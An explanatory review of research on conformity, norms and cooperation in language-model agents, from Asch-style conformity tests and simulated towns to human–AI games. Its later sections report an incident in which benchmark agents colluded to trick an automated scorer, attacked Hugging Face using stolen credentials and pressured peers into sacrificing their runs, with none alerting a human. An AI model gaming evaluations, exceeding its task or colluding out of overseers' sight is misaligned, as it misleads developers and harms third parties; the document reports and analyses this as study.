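In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people judged which of three lines matched another in length. Many gave an obviously wrong answer after everyone else in the room had given it. In 1955, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished informational conformity, where people treat others' answers as evidence, from normative conformity, where people go along with others to be accepted or to avoid conflict. Norms require normative conformity, because a group can't enforce a norm on a member who only wants to be right.

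*Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested small models on questions they could answer correctly, after showing them several invented participants who all gave the same wrong answer. The models often switched to that answer, especially when the majority was larger or when they had been less confident to begin with. This suggests informational conformity, in which others' answers are treated as evidence of what is correct. Invented participants who gave a mixture of wrong answers had little effect. Models with instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, conformed less than the versions without it, so the tendency seems to come mainly from the original training text.

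No norm can exist when the other participants are only lines of text, because they can't react to anything. Anagnou and Salge call the model's behaviour an emulated regularity. The model reproduces agreement that human communities once enforced and wrote about.

To separate the two kinds of conformity, *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) uses a question with no right answer: whether to display an apple or a banana in a meeting room. In the prompt, the model preferred one fruit and the colleagues it had asked preferred the other. Different versions changed whether the ballot was secret or named, whether the vote counted towards a performance review, and whether the colleagues were strangers or regular teammates, none of which affects which fruit looks better.

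Four of the six models switched more often when the ballot was named. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to that but switched much more often when the vote would affect its review. Only the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, never conformed. All the models that conformed for these social reasons also conformed for an informational reason, when the prompt said that the colleagues had seen the room.

Anagnou and Salge take this as evidence of an emulated stake in being accepted. The result is suggestive, but mentioning a performance review also strongly cues how the story should continue, and a model could follow that cue without any general tendency to seek approval. They also ran most of the models with little or no randomness, so repeating a prompt 120 times adds little evidence.

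The latest models also conform, but not to every answer. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, asked six models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, to fill a gap in a sentence 100 times. They then told each model that ten others had all chosen a different word. When the model already used that word sometimes, it chose it 49 percentage points more often on average. The increase was 30 points for a new word with a similar meaning, and there was no increase for a word with a very different meaning. The models seem to conform mostly because they treat the others' choices as evidence about which word fits. A group of such models might therefore settle easily on one of several reasonable customs but resist an arbitrary one, and many human norms are arbitrary.

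### Simulated towns

In 2026 the press reported on groups of agents that turned to crime in a simulated town. The company Emergence AI built the town, and Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, describe how it works. Ten agents live there for 15 days, with jobs such as engineer or conflict mediator. They have to keep up their energy to survive. They can talk, work, steal and punch each other, and they can pass laws at the town hall with 70 per cent of the vote. The company ran five towns with the same rules and roles, four with a single model each and one with a mixture. Yetman (2026), in *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision*, gives the crime figures for the single-model towns:

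| Model | Crimes | What happened to the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All survived, with a stable government |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | All died within a week, having neglected to keep themselves alive |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | All died within four days |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | All survived |

Three of the ten agents in the mixed town survived. The Claude agents there committed crimes, though they had committed none in a town with only Claude agents. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's good behaviour depends partly on the agents around it, much as Bicchieri thinks people's behaviour depends on those around them.

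Each town ran only once, however, so nobody can tell how much of the difference between them was luck. According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the developers think the agents committed crimes because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. That explanation is doubtful, because the Grok agents committed all their crimes in the first four days.

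The town had a constitution and a police station, but reporting a crime had no effect. Order in the Claude town therefore can't have depended on punishment for crimes, and Claude's restraint probably came from its training.

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, rebuilt the town to see what enforcement would change, and ran it 79 times with Grok agents. Runs with identical rules varied widely, which is another reason to be cautious about the original five runs. In one set of runs, victims could report a crime from anywhere, and the town then punished the offender. A single agent committed at least 86 per cent of the crimes in every run and received 54 of the 57 punishments. Offenders typically committed another crime within about an hour of game time. They also took revenge on the agents who had reported them.

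The main offender's prompt had encouraged its behaviour, so this may show only that instructions can outweigh sanctions. Among the other agents, crime may have fallen when a tamper-proof record made it easier to prove. The runs with the record had less crime in four of five comparisons, but a result at least that favourable would occur by chance about one time in five. Software that blocked harmful actions did reliably stop crime. Hyland-Wood and colleagues helped design this software, which works whether or not an agent has any understanding of norms.

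### Did the payoffs decide the result?

Most of these experiments give the agents a goal. The prompt in the naming game sets out the rewards for matching, and the prompt in the donor game instructs each agent to finish with as many units as it can. Mathematical models had already shown that such payoffs can produce conventions and cooperation. Anagnou and Salge therefore argue that the experiments show language models can sustain a norm when given a reason to, but not which norms they would form on their own.

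Laboratory games with people, such as the game with forty tokens, also set the players' payoffs for them, and researchers still learn about cooperation from them. Anagnou and Salge accept the comparison but point out that much is known about what people care about outside the laboratory, so researchers can check a game against ordinary life. Very little is known about what language models treat as important when nobody has told them.

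Their objection is strongest against the naming game, where the payoffs alone can explain why agents agree on a letter. It is weaker against the donor game, where Claude and GPT-4o agents had the same instructions and payoffs, but one model's groups became more generous and the other's less. Some difference between the models must have mattered, but it could have been an emulated stake in fairness, better strategic reasoning, or a habit of rewriting advice in a kinder tone. Leaving out the goal, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did, doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model may recognise a famous game and infer what players usually want.

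Anagnou and Salge propose running the same group twice, once with explicit points and once with only a vague, value-laden instruction, to see which behaviour persists without the points. Repeating this with a model before and after its assistant training would help to show where a stake came from. The agents would also need real ways to reward and punish each other, which the conformity studies lacked. For agents already at work, researchers could replay the logs with the channels for reward and punishment removed.

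All of this requires measuring what agents do after a sanction, because language models apologise readily. Jacniacki and Bilski reported that Claude usually responded to a group's disapproval, but they counted apologies together with changes in behaviour. If a harsher sanction produces only a longer apology, it isn't affecting anything the agent acts to protect.

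## How agents behave with people and in real use

Most of the agents in these experiments dealt only with other programs. In real use, they also have to deal with people, who may treat a machine differently from another person.

### The machine penalty

When people play games for money, they tend to cooperate less with a machine than with another person, even when the payoffs are identical. Researchers call this the machine penalty. Distrust doesn't seem to be the only cause. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) cites a 2021 study in which people expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human, but cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it.

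Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, tested whether a language model could remove the penalty. They recruited 1,152 students in China to play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. Players earned 70 points each if both cooperated and 40 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 80 and the other player earned 10. Each player sent two messages before choosing.

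The partners were either other students or GPT-4 agents with one of three personas. The cooperative agents gave weight to both players' earnings, the fair agents did too but put somewhat more weight on their own interests, and the selfish agents gave weight only to their own earnings. Half the students knew whether their partner was a person or a machine, and the rest knew only that it could be either.

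Students who knew they were playing with AI agents cooperated with fair agents about as often as students cooperated with each other. They cooperated less with cooperative agents, by about half a standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary), and less with selfish agents, by nearly a whole standard deviation. The cooperative agents almost always cooperated, and a student who expected this could earn 80 points instead of 70 by defecting. Students who didn't know what they were playing with also cooperated less with cooperative agents, but only by about a fifth of a standard deviation. People may therefore be more willing to exploit a generous partner when they know it is a machine.

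The fair agents sometimes promised to cooperate and then defected, mostly to avoid losing out or ending up behind. Wang and colleagues think these lapses helped because they resemble people's readiness to stop cooperating with those who don't reciprocate. This is doubtful, because partners met only once and chose at the same time, so a broken promise could not have been retaliation against the person it hurt. The evidence linking occasional lapses to more cooperation also comes from comparing agents whose personas differed in other ways. A better test would vary how often the same agent breaks its promises.

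The best predictor of whether a student cooperated was her estimate of how often other students in the same condition cooperated. Bicchieri would call this estimate an empirical expectation. The estimates were highest among students who played with fair agents. These agents may have made cooperation seem normal, but the students gave their estimates after the game, so they may have assumed that others behaved as they did themselves.

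Anwar and Georgalos ran a newer experiment, in which 234 people played against GPT-5.2 or each other. Players kept the same partner, and each game had an 80 per cent chance of continuing after every round. Without any conversation, people cooperated with the AI in 49 per cent of rounds. A single chat before the first round raised this to 84 per cent, and chatting before every round raised it to 85 per cent. When everyone could chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with another person, although this difference had faded by the last three games. The experiment can't show whether people cooperate less with an AI than with a person when they can't talk, because no pairs of people played without chatting.

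Talking wasn't enough to remove the penalty for Wang and colleagues' cooperative agents, perhaps because their players never met the same partner twice. In Anwar and Georgalos's game, by contrast, repetition made cooperation worthwhile, as it did in CoopEval. Against a partner that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, someone who always cooperates can expect 150 points over a game of average length, while someone who always defects can expect only 105. Self-interest therefore gave people reason enough to cooperate if they trusted the AI to do the same. The AI nearly always cooperated, and when cooperation broke down, the person had almost always defected first.

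### Dividing money on someone's behalf

An agent usually acts for somebody, and other people may object to what it does even if its user is satisfied. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) reports a study in which 1,153 people in the UK judged ways for one person to split £10 with another who had no say. Some participants read that the first person chose the split, and others that this person let a language model choose. Participants rated eleven splits from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate", and could earn a bonus by giving the most common answer. The ratings therefore measure what people thought others would approve of, which is close to what Bicchieri means by a normative expectation.

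Both groups rated an equal split as the most appropriate. But people rated eight of the eleven splits lower when a model made the choice. On a scale from −1 to 1, the difference was 0.21 when the recipient got £4 and 0.20 when the split was equal. Since even an equal split was rated lower, people may object partly to leaving such a decision to a machine. Some also seemed to expect more generosity from a model. Nearly twice as many people thought giving away the whole £10 was the best choice for a model as thought so for a person.

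In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans judged a game in which the recipient can reject an offer, leaving both sides with nothing. People reject unfair offers in this game to punish the person who made them. Participants found it about as acceptable for a model to reject an offer on someone's behalf as for a person to do so. This is encouraging for the proposal by Hadfield and her co-authors that AI agents should help enforce norms by refusing to deal with those who break them.

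Niszczota and Antoniou also expected people to be more accepting of someone rejecting an offer if a model had made it, especially if the offer was stingy. Participants were more accepting overall, but the difference was clear only for offers that gave the recipient more than half. Perhaps people suspect a mistake when a machine gives away most of its user's money. The participants only rated descriptions, so the experiments don't show how they would treat a real agent.

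### Judging who deserves help

People also ask language models for advice about each other, which could affect cooperation even when no AI agent takes part. People often help those with a good reputation, hoping to earn one themselves. Whether this supports cooperation depends on how they judge someone who refuses to help a person with a bad reputation, since the refusal may be selfish or may be a just punishment for free-riding.

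Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, gave 21 models 43,200 short scenarios in which one person helps another or refuses to. The models were given the other person's reputation, good or bad, and then judged the first person as good or bad. Almost all agreed that it is good to help someone with a good reputation and bad to refuse, but they disagreed about how to judge helping or refusing someone with a bad reputation.

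The researchers then simulated how these judgements would affect cooperation. A hundred simulated people repeatedly decided whether to help each other, and help was worth five times as much to the recipient as what the giver gave up. They tended to copy whoever was doing well, and everyone judged by the same rule. The table shows four standard rules, which differ only in how they treat someone who meets a person with a bad reputation.

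| Rule | Helping a person with a bad reputation | Refusing to help them | Share of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | about 96% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | about 75% |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | about 51% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | about 24% |

Under image scoring, anyone who punishes a free-rider by refusing to help damages their own reputation. Under stern judging, refusing gives them a good reputation. Shunning gives a bad reputation to everyone who meets a free-rider, whatever they do, so bad reputations spread.

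Most of the models judged by a norm between image scoring and simple standing, which would produce roughly 50 to 75 per cent cooperation. Newer versions were usually closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging, and its judgements produced the most cooperation.

That advantage disappeared when the simulated people formed their own opinions instead of sharing one public record. Suppose Ann refuses to help Bob. Under stern judging, Carol approves because she thinks Bob is a free-rider, while Dan disapproves because he thinks Bob is decent. Carol and Dan disagree about Ann as well as Bob, and their disagreements multiply as they judge more people. Without the public record, Llama 3.3 70B's judgements produced almost no cooperation. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged by something close to image scoring, under which Carol and Dan would both disapprove of Ann. Its judgements produced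 only moderate cooperation, but cooperation fell much less without a public record.

Prompts could change the models' judgements, but not always for the better. When Pires and colleagues asked the models to consider what would happen if everyone judged as they did, two models moved towards shunning, the worst rule for cooperation when reputations are public. A similar question had helped the fishing agents in GovSim, but that prompt also included how much they could safely catch.

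These models are now old. The simulation assumes that people adopt a model's judgements completely, but in practice they would combine them with their own opinions. The models were also less consistent than a single rule, because their verdicts varied with the situation and, to a smaller extent, with the gender and cultural background that people's names suggested.

### Agents that gave up their own tasks

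In November 2026, i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* reported that some AI agents had given up their chance of finishing a task to help their group. This happened in July, when OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and describe their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

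Each agent was supposed to work alone, but some had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the benchmark. While looking for ways to cheat, agents found they could leave each other messages. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. Their main shared aim was to trick the automated scorer into passing them. Around 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to try to learn how the scorer worked.

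Some of the group's experiments could ruin the task of any agent that tried them. One leading agent assigned others as recruiters, who looked for agents with little of their computing budget left and urged them to volunteer. One volunteer tried to delay its experiment by two hours, but another agent told it to honour its commitment because the result would save "hundreds" of others. The volunteer reasoned that "continuity and fairness says go" and apparently decided to go ahead. Wijk and colleagues report "a number of cases" in which volunteers crashed or ended their own runs while providing useful information, but give no total in their summary.

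Many of the volunteers thought they had less to lose than this suggests. They had already seen the answer to their task by a route the rules didn't allow, and they expected the scorer to disqualify them for it, though OpenAI's scorer didn't check for this. One reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero", so the sacrifice was rational. Agents also considered their own interests. The agent that first suggested one risky experiment cancelled its own attempt minutes before finishing, because it thought the danger to its task was too great.

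The agents at OpenAI were still very cooperative. They freely shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and the investigators noticed no free-riding. Each agent had its own task, but many also reasoned about helping their "peers" or the "collective". In contrast, the models that Tewolde and colleagues told to maximise their own points nearly always defected when nothing rewarded cooperation.

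The group also developed rules. An agent could post HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, or VETO to stop a plan. In one case, an agent found that a shared file had disappeared while its owner, another agent, was silent. Only the owner was allowed to replace the file, and the agent hesitated to break that rule. It looked up what others had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it.

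Other agents mentioned these rules but did little to follow them. One announced a risky plan, waited about 40 seconds for vetoes, which was too short for anyone to respond, and then went ahead. Some agents ignored HOLD messages. Counting how often agents mention a rule would therefore overstate how well they follow it.

The agents also knew rules from outside the group, but mostly set them aside. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was not part of their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. At least one refused entirely. Another agent asked the group whether it could email a researcher to request access to data, and dropped the idea when a peer vetoed it as manipulative.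 The agent that vetoed it had itself found the stolen credentials that helped start the attack. A handful of agents considered alerting a human, but none tried.

### Loyalty or obedience?

i24NEWS reports that Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University, suggested three possible reasons for the sacrifices. Developers train models to be agreeable, so the models may give in to repeated pressure. The models' training text contains many stories of solidarity and self-sacrifice. And some developers may train agents in groups and reward them for a shared result. If the second explanation is right, the sacrifices are an example of an emulated stake, here a concern for the group that the model picked up from human writing.

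*Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a way to tell some of these explanations apart. If agents were trying to benefit the group, they should have sacrificed more readily when they expected the benefit to be larger. If they were following instructions, their choices should have depended on what the recruiters told them and how hard the recruiters pushed. The METR report contains examples that fit each account. In many cases, recruiters applied pressure by describing the benefit, so the pressure and the expected benefit went together.

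An experiment could separate the effect of the recruiter's message from that of the expected benefit by returning an agent to the moment before its decision and changing only one of them. Wijk and colleagues couldn't do this with the model most responsible for the incident, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it. They also examined only agents that had used the message board, a small minority of those in the test, so they can't tell how many of the others would have made the same choices.

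OpenAI set the dates for the investigation and agreed a list of seven questions with the investigators. It could also remove confidential material, although the investigators say that, apart from the removals they noted, it took out nothing important to their conclusions. The three investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI to analyse it, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. Readers criticised these limits in the comments on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. One commenter pointed to a case where the AI analyst failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour had been malicious and deceptive.

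People may also be steering the agents. On a social network for AI agents such as Moltbook, an owner can tell an agent what to post. If one agent scolds another, the post alone doesn't show whether the agent or its owner decided to enforce the norm. This was less of a problem in the OpenAI incident, where investigators could trace almost every message to the agent that wrote it and read its reasoning.

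### Cooperation at other people's expense

The agents on the message board cooperated to get passing scores they hadn't earned, and the sacrifices made the group more effective at this. Success would have misled OpenAI about what its models could do, and the attempt harmed Hugging Face, which had no part in the test.

The Centre for Human Progress warns that agents able to bargain with each other could also collude, as companies do when they form a cartel. Suppose competition between two shops keeps the price of a product at £7. If the shops' pricing agents agree to charge £10 and 100 customers still buy, the shops gain £300 and the customers lose the same amount. To sustain the higher price, each agent has to avoid undercutting the other, notice if the other undercuts it, and punish that with a price war. The same abilities sustain cooperation in a public goods game. Calvano and colleagues'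 pricing programs, which could not talk to each other, had learned to use these abilities against customers.

A few agents may be enough to change how a whole population behaves. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, cite evidence that players who stick to a cooperative strategy can sustain cooperation among more selfish people. Mathematical models suggest that a small fraction of artificial agents that always cooperate could do the same. But Han and colleagues point out that these models usually treat each agent as independent, whereas many real agents may belong to one company or act for one interest group. Such agents could be dependable partners to everyone and still coordinate to benefit their owner.

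Whether cooperation among agents is good depends on how it affects people outside the group. Most experiments with games can't measure this, because everyone affected is a player. Adding customers who must pay whatever prices the agents set would let researchers test whether agents that cooperate well with each other also take account of anyone else.
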